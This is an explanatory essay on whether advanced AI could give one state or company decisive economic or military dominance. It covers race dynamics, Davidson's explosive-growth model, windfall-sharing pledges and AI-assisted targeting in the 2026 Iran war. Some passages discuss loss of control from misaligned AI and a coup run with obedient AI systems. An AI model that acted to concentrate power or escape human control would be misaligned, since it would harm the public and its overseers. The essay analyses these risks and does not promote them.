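# How wealth and power from advanced AI affect competition between states

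## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced AI may make the companies that own it very rich and the states that control it very powerful. Some writers on AI and international politics conclude that states will compete unusually hard for it, and that the competition will lead them to neglect safety, transparency and democratic accountability. People use this argument both to warn against a race and to urge their own country to win one.

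Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The owners of advanced AI are the companies that build frontier models, the companies' shareholders, and the governments able to direct the companies. Between them, these owners decide how to build the models and who may use them. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run the models.

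Two further terms describe AI that may not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. US federal documents since 29 September 2026 use "Super Intelligence" differently, to mean AI in general, including chatbots. President Trump signed an order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

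### Five claims

The argument bundles together five claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

*A lead in AI brings economic dominance.* For this to be true, AI would have to take over so much valuable work, including research, that the leading country's economy outgrew its rivals' for years. The most dramatic route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and so speeds up its own progress. The leader would also have to keep the gains. The claim looks weak if rivals can copy frontier models within months, if cheap AI services spread the benefit to every country that buys them, or if factories and supply chains limit growth however capable the software becomes.

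*A lead in AI brings military dominance.* For this to be true, AI would have to do more than make an army faster or cheaper. The lead would have to survive the other side's countermeasures and spies, and against a nuclear power it would have to blunt the threat of retaliation. The government would also need real control over the companies that build the models. In the extreme case, the lead is a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. The holder would be like a supermarket chain with enough reserves to sell below cost until every other shop in town closed. The chain may never do so, but every shopkeeper knows that it could. Nobody has such an advantage if rivals soon counter each new AI weapon, or if the weaker side can still do unbearable damage.

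*States that believe this compete harder.* Because states act on what they believe, a race could start over a prize that does not exist. The usual mechanism is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. States can also compete by holding a rival back. They can use export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad, usually enforced through licences. The United States, for example, limits sales of AI chips to China. The most extreme option is preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It would count against the claim if governments talked of a race while selling their rival the equipment needed to compete, or if they agreed on limits and then kept to them.

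*Competitors spend less on safety.* For this to happen, safety work must take time or money that could otherwise go into staying ahead, and a rival must be close enough for a delay to matter. Developers are more tempted to cut safety work when others would bear some of the harm from an accident. A hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others, much as a speeding driver endangers people in other cars. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have modeled this kind of race formally. But customers might pay more for safer products, or a developer with a comfortable lead might give up some of it to be more careful.

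*Competition weakens transparency and democratic accountability.* For this claim to be true, rivalry between states must cause companies and governments to hide more or escape more oversight. That cause is hard to establish because a company that dislikes regulation has good reason to bring up China even if it isn't worried about China. A weakened law therefore proves little unless someone shows that fear of a rival changed votes. Legislatures passing disclosure rules in the middle of a race would be evidence against the claim.

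### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to decisive strategic advantage, a term he used in the strong sense of a lead sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that whether any project gets such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish the transition before a second one starts it. If it takes decades, several projects can advance side by side and none gains a decisive lead. Bostrom also estimated that the runners-up in developing six strategic technologies of the twentieth century were between about one month and five years behind. A delay of that size would end a runner-up's chances in a very fast transition but hardly matter in a very slow one.

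Readers were arguing about this within months. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a jump, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. Another commenter cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires. Others replied that disease, hostages and many local allies had also helped the Spaniards. It is still hard to say how much of that victory the technology explains, which is a reason to be cautious about identifying a decisive lead in advance.

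Russian president Vladimir Putin gave the idea its slogan in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). According to GantNews, he added that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly, and promised that Russia, if it led, would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. His remarks show that the head of a nuclear-armed state was willing to say in public that AI confers such power, but they are not evidence that it does.

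Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published the latest full statement of the argument, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, in October 2026. They warn the United States against racing China to AGI and name three dangers. The most obvious is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win.

The next danger they describe is war, which could start in several ways. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might hand even nuclear decisions to machines. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles by satellite, so two of them might each expect to win the same war. A government might also attack because it feared that the balance of power was about to shift permanently. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a preventive attack over seemingly harmless research, because officials may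 dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They think this restraint could fail if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. They add that a race would worsen the existing quarrel over Taiwan, whose status China disputes and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Loss of control is the danger that has no precedent in earlier arms races. It arises from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI. A race would then leave less time for alignment research, draw money and staff away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. It would also encourage secrecy, which would prevent a proper public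 debate about the risks. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone.

One serious reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in a 2024 series of essays that the United States should compete fiercely. He held that a healthy lead lets a country slow down at the critical moment and use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not strike first and that Washington would choose to use its lead that way. They doubt both, and point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. The two sides disagree about how a leading country would behave, which neither can observe yet.

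Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about the premises. New ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Talk of a race is mostly American, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, but Rendall and colleagues fear that the talk could cause a race by persuading Beijing that it has to compete. Their paper synthesizes other people's work and has no new data, and the gravest danger it describes depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. The advice to avoid a race does not depend on all of the premises, though, since a mistaken fear of a decisive advantage could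 start a war as easily as a correct one.

### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy.

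One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or "state-like actors" rush AI out for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity. The table gives the four highest-scoring risks, first if governments and companies continue as they are and then if they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

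| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | about 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | about 11% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the order of the four rows means little. In the last column, modest efforts cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three, which suggests that the experts think racing is comparatively easy to reduce. However, each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be. One proposed that developers set up a shared insurance company and police each other through it, but was less certain about the international level, where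 states compete.

There are several reasons to treat the 16.6% as a measure of informed worry. Only 68 of the 272 respondents claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who choose to study a danger may rate it higher than others would. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consists of risk specialists with no record as forecasters. When every expert could pick three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the top five; weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%. The category also combines races between companies with races between states, so the score doesn't show how much of the danger comes from geopolitics.

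### Who is competing

That mixture also exists outside the survey. A handful of American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build many of the world's frontier models and compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. If one of them skimps on testing, it may be worried about a rival in the same city rather than one abroad. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with the American companies and with each other, and have published many open-weight models that people in other countries can run.

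The governments of the United States and China matter most. Each can fund its companies, regulate them, buy from them and restrict what they sell abroad, but a government and its companies do not always want the same thing. For example, a chip-maker may want to sell to a country whose AI development its government hopes to slow.

Everyone else has less say. Other states mostly depend on foreign models and chips, although Taiwan's factories give it an importance far beyond its size. Most people either use advanced AI or are affected, as employees and citizens, by decisions that others make with it. The experts in the Delphi study rated these two groups the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators.

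## Whether a lead in AI could let one country outgrow the rest

Investors have already put a price on some of the predicted wealth. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a first sale (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed the first day at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion. They closed the second day at $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). *Fortune* reported in December that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the sale but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

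The last of those swings added about $700 billion to Anthropic's value within days, although the business can hardly have changed that much. A share price reflects investors' guesses about future profit. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to Thairath. At that rate, annual sales would be $46 billion. The company was worth about 38 times that amount at its first-day price, so buyers expected much more growth.

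Some of those who stand to gain most from that growth have no say in it. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after its IPO and Google held 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Together they had invested about $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share with no claim on profits but 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the board's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors, according to Zinner. To turn Anthropic's value into national power, the US government would have to tax it or direct what the company does.

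Compute is a more direct measure of what each country can do with AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China at 15%. Those figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which counted large clusters of AI chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI published new estimates based mainly on customs records, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and faces American export controls. The two sets of figures measure different things,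 so China's share did not necessarily fall from 15% to 10%. Both show a large American lead, and the newer ones suggest that it is growing.

### Who would keep the profits

A frontier model costs a great deal of money before it earns any. According to Zinner, Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September 2026. Lichtenberg found in the prospectus that it owes Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Few newcomers could sign such contracts. Serving another customer takes some compute but no retraining, so a company with many customers can have a lower training cost per customer than a small rival.

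A shortage of compute helps the companies that already own it, because they can raise prices and choose whom to serve. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

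AI could also redirect money that now goes to wages. Suppose an Italian insurer pays its claims clerks €500,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work with €50,000 of compute. If only one company, based in California, sells such a system, it can charge €490,000 and keep most of what the clerks earned as profit. If five companies sell one, they will undercut each other until the price is not far above €50,000. The insurer then keeps the saving, or passes it on to policyholders if it has competitors. The clerks lose their wages either way, but competition between AI companies keeps most of the gain in Italy.

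There is some reason to expect the AI market to be competitive. In June 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but its lead "could be fleeting", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Open-weight models also limit prices, since customers who can run one themselves will pay for a frontier model only what its advantages are worth to them. This competition should worry an investor in Anthropic. An American strategist might welcome it for speeding up progress, but has reason to worry that if American companies compete away their profits, much of the benefit of American AI will go to foreign customers.

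### How a small lead could become a large one

High profits alone would not make one country dominant; its economy would have to keep growing faster than everyone else's. Tom Davidson examined whether this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He called the work speculative and his conclusions "lightly held". He was interested in the question because a country could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing its rivals, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He left war and threats of war out of the analysis.

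Economies have lately grown at roughly steady percentage rates, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same, so a country that starts 10% larger is still 10% larger a century later.

Davidson argues that AGI could change this, provided it comes with robots that can do physical work. At present, a richer country can buy more machines but cannot add many more workers, because people take two decades to raise. With AGI and robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on labour again. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

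The simplest equation with this property makes growth proportional to the square of output:

dY/dt = aY²

Here Y is output, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Solving the equation for an economy that starts at size Y₀ gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

The table shows how two economies that start at 1.1 and 1 change over time if they don't trade or share technology. Time is measured as a × t.

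| a × t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 92% |

Nearly all of the divergence comes at the end. If the smaller economy starts out growing at 3% a year, it reaches the 0.5 row after about 17 years, the 0.8 row after 27 and the 0.9 row after 30. In the last three years or so, the leader goes from less than twice its rival's size to eleven times. A government watching the economic statistics would have little warning, and one that understood the equation might panic early. The smaller country does not become poor, since its output has grown tenfold, but its decline relative to the leader matters more for its power than for its living standards.

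The formula makes the larger economy's output infinite at a × t = 0.909, shortly after the last row. That is impossible, so some physical limit must take over first, and how far apart the two countries end up depends on when it does. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of world output. He finds it plausible that both mental labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks with the best technology physically possible.

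### Will growth speed up at all?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Anthropic, extrapolating from how people used its models in late 2025, suggested 1.8% a year for a decade, or nearly 20% in total. Both figures appear in CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that AI could do at the time, so it is a poor guide to a world with AGI. But even at Anthropic's much higher rate, the economy would grow only somewhat faster and come nowhere near doubling every two years.

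The main reason to doubt that a lead in AI could let one country outgrow the rest is that growth depends on physical production. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, doubling about every seven months. World output has grown far more slowly, because chips are only one of the things an economy needs. Even the growth in compute may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI pointed out that the leading AI developers have been expanding faster than the total supply by taking a bigger share of it. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as factories make chips, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

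Davidson answers that robots could build the factories, the power stations and more robots. He estimates that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. That is slower than his figure of weeks, but still about thirty times faster than recent economic growth. He and most economists disagree mainly about whether machines can soon do almost all physical work, including the awkward jobs that delay construction. If people still have to do a tenth of that work, the number of people limits growth, however capable the software is.

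If physical production limits growth, the country with the best models may not benefit most. According to CFR, China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and dominates the supply of critical minerals that chips require. Davidson thinks China would have a better chance of producing more than half of world output if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

### Trade and the size of the bloc

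Unlike real countries, the two economies in the table did not trade. If the United States and Britain trade freely, they behave more like one large economy, so the relevant size in the equation is that of the whole trading bloc.

A leading country that cuts itself off from trade can fall behind if the rest of the world forms a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output. Suppose it cuts itself off, the other 75% forms a bloc, and everyone gets the new technology at the same time. The bloc starts three times as large, so it grows three times as fast. With starting sizes of 1 and 3, the American share falls from 25% to under 5% by the time a × t reaches 0.3. A country that hopes to outgrow everyone else therefore needs more than half of world output before it stops trading.

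Davidson thinks that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is about 25%, so it can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. An alliance could outgrow the rest more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

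Even a country that produced most of the world's output would lose some of its own by cutting itself off, since no country makes everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from ASML, a Dutch company, and without them the United States would have to work out for itself what ASML already knows. Forethought's analysis includes a case in which a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce most of the world's output, and could recover within weeks if its economy was by then doubling that fast. It might threaten a break to get better terms of trade, or gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

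This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. If the United States started with 55% of world output and its economy shrank to a third of its former size while the others shrank only to half, its share would fall to about 45%, and under the equation the advantage would pass to the other side. A country that broke off trade would be gambling that its supply chains were less fragile than the other side's, at a time when both sides could see what was at stake.

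### Copying and spying

Davidson is least sure of his argument when it comes to technological diffusion, the spread of an invention from its makers to everyone else. Countries that are behind can grow faster than the leader by copying what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

Suppose instead that each country's growth rate depends on the combined output of both, because every discovery reaches them at the same time. Growth is still explosive, but both economies grow at the same rate, so a 10% lead stays at 10%. Explosive growth makes one country dominant only if that country can keep much of what it learns to itself.

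AI secrets have been hard to keep so far. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with extra computation. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. Anyone who buys access to a model can train another model on its answers, and spies and hackers can steal information that is not for sale. A rival can learn how a new robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

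Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, superintelligent American systems tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they build, are then in Germany. If several American companies were competing for the German contract, the Germans might keep most of the gains.

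Washington could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers, who could turn to Chinese suppliers. Davidson thinks that stopping diffusion would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that the United States lacks this coordination. Its companies compete with one another, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies to dominate them. He can imagine such an effort if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He thinks it more likely that an alliance led by the United States would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on AI chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to build up AI infrastructure together and see only "a narrow window to pull ahead".

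China might find the coordination easier than the United States would. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, so most of the country's AI knowledge is in private hands. Segal writes that Chinese companies and the state do not always want the same thing, but that the Communist Party is in command. But China has far less compute to use in secret.

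Keeping research secret might also get easier. If AI systems took over the research, fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and a defender with better AI might keep hackers out. But a hacker who got in could copy all the AI systems doing the research, since a model's trained parameters are just a very large file. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### Does the inventor win?

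The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a different doubt, based on history. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares the usual explanation of how countries gain economic power, that they dominate the newest industries, with another, that they spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. A general-purpose technology is one that nearly every industry can use, such as electricity.

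In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. The country had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could install the new methods in one factory after another. A century later the United States stayed ahead of Japan, even though Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry and many Americans expected it to take first place. In Ding's account, the United States kept its lead because it had far more people who could put computers to use across the economy.

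Recent figures fit Ding's distinction between inventing and adopting. CFR reported that Microsoft's estimate of how many people used generative AI in the second half of 2025 placed the United Arab Emirates and Singapore near the top and the United States twenty-fourth. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms late that year, 27% did not use AI at all and only 7% used it significantly. These figures are weak evidence about growth because they are a year old and do not distinguish a student's chatbot from an automated factory. They do show that the United States, which had most of the compute, did not have the most widespread use.

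Ding's cases are evidence against the idea that the first country to build AGI automatically becomes dominant. They are weaker evidence against Davidson's mechanism, because a country that adopted AGI everywhere while others delayed could still outgrow them, whoever had invented it. The history also may not apply to AGI. Older technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them. AGI could do much of the engineering and training itself, in which case a shortage of skilled people would hold back adoption much less. It could not so easily remove the other obstacles, such as building permits or managers who would rather wait.

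### Breaking ranks

An alliance that outgrew its rivals could then split, with some members outgrowing the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. By the logic of the equation, 51 of them could form a bloc and far outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their 25 partners, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc might foresee this and refuse.

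He finds two replies convincing. The bloc's members might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group among them could use as a reason to break away. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from seceding. The first reply requires a lot of trust from allies, since a smaller partner could believe in democracy and still worry about depending permanently on the country with the data centres.

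Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion, but he does not know whether it would. This is a weak forecast because it depends on a change in growth that most economists doubt and on a policy that would hurt the companies and allies the country relied on. But the arithmetic is sound, and officials do not need to think the outcome likely to act on it. A cautious government might place great value on being ahead if there were even a modest chance that a small lead would become permanent.

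A country might make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Technology has limits, so the leader's technology would eventually stop improving and other countries would catch up. But if the leader had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy before then, the others could match its technology, but their economies would never be as large. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of the resources in space, since the others would have strong reasons to stop it.

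Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and judged this plausible but unlikely. The company would need to gain a monopoly on frontier AI and then build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which is Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the relevant moment is the end of an intelligence explosion, when faster doubling is more plausible. The company would also have to persuade its government not to interfere while it built an industrial base larger than any country's.

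### Promising to share a windfall

If AI might make a company extremely rich, others could ask it to promise part of the money in advance. Bostrom first proposed this, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company that adopted the clause would commit to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the commitment take effect only if profits exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output, and they argue that American corporate law allows a company to make it.

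A company can more easily promise to share a huge profit before it makes one. If it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 trillion profit and promises to give away a tenth, it gives up $200 million on average, which it might well pay for goodwill with the public and its own staff. Once it has made the $2 trillion, the same promise costs $200 billion, and shareholders would probably object. No company is close to profits on that scale. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 1% of it is over $1 trillion, while Anthropic's entire revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in mid-2026.

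A company can easily promise to share its future profits, but the promise may be hard to enforce. By the time the clause applied, the company would be richer than most of the governments whose courts might hear the case. It could also move profits into subsidiaries, or spend so heavily on expansion that it reported no profit, much as the company in Davidson's example would put everything into more robots. Companies that had not signed would owe nothing and could use the money to pull ahead. The clause also shares out income, while a rival government may care more about who controls the technology, so an American company's promise of payments would do little to make China feel safe.

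The nearest thing to a windfall clause at a frontier developer so far is the fund that Anthropic announced in October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company committed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and said it might use them for donations to charities or direct payments to "specific populations". It named workers who lose out to AI as one concern. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing, explains that the board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, and the price must close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. The share price was about $120 on 4 December.

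The co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate that the fund, staff pledges and company matching could together provide $156 billion for charity, about a quarter of what Americans gave in 2025. Sceptics doubt that so much will be available, which is reasonable given the swings in the share price.

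The fund differs from the clause in ways that matter if AI makes one company or country dominant. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an obligation that would take effect when profits became enormous. Anthropic's additional contributions are optional and depend on the share price, which can rise in any stock-market boom. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary. Token Runner found that until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides who gets the money, and the shares can be donated or sold. Neither the announcement nor the filing gives people in other countries a claim on the fund.

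## AI targeting in the Iran war and who controls military AI

The claim that AI brings military dominance is easier to examine than the claim about growth, because the United States has already used AI in a war. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude the day before the bombing began.

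### How Maven works

Maven brings together information that analysts used to look up in separate programs. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, it takes in surveillance and intelligence data and shows the results on one screen. Object-recognition software marks things that look like vehicles, launchers or military buildings. An analyst compares a marked location with what the intelligence agencies already know about it, and may propose it as a target. Maven then helps rank the targets and choose a weapon for each, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on the screen, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Finally, a human decides whether to attack.

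The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A language model is useful for this because much intelligence is text. For example, if analysts have 300 reports that mention a port, a model can pick out the dozen that mention missile deliveries for a person to read first. But the model cannot tell from those reports alone whether a warehouse at the port has since become a clinic.

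Keeping target records up to date is a separate job. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to a *Times* story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

### The strike on the school in Minab

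On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, an American television station. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's investigation in September found that at least 123 children died.

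Within two weeks, two American officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Trump has not accepted this finding. Asked about it in June, he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and that "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about why the school was hit comes from anonymous officials. They told reporters that the military had relied on outdated intelligence and believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had once belonged to the neighbouring military complex. According to The Washington Post (2026), officials had mistaken it for an arms depot, and one person familiar with the strike described initial confusion over why it was on the target list. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, as Semafor pointed out, but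 a reviewer would have noticed the change only by comparing them with older images.

Accounts of AI's part in the error vary. Semafor's sources blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on sources who had worked on the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, so the headline overstates AI's role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts could all be true. Maven may have recommended the school because a human-made record listed it as military, and an officer may have approved the strike because Maven recommended it.

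Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision. They are probably right, but human judgment offers little protection when it is based on the same outdated record that the software used.

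The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, which investigators sent to US Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the case then needed more examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*.

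### What the speed was worth

Suppose a team needs four hours to prepare a strike and Maven cuts this to ten minutes. To prepare 1,000 strikes in a day, the military would need about 167 teams working around the clock without Maven, but only seven with it. If someone also spends half an hour checking each target against recent images, the checks would take 21 people working around the clock. Checking is then the slowest step, and a commander who wants more strikes will be tempted to shorten it. The harm from shortening it grows with the number of strikes. If 1% of the target records are wrong and nobody catches the errors, 1,000 strikes will hit ten wrong places.

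Maven probably sped up targeting by less than one would infer from the 1,000 strikes in a day. Officials had been choosing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav. The number of strikes also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles, which the United States had before it had Maven.

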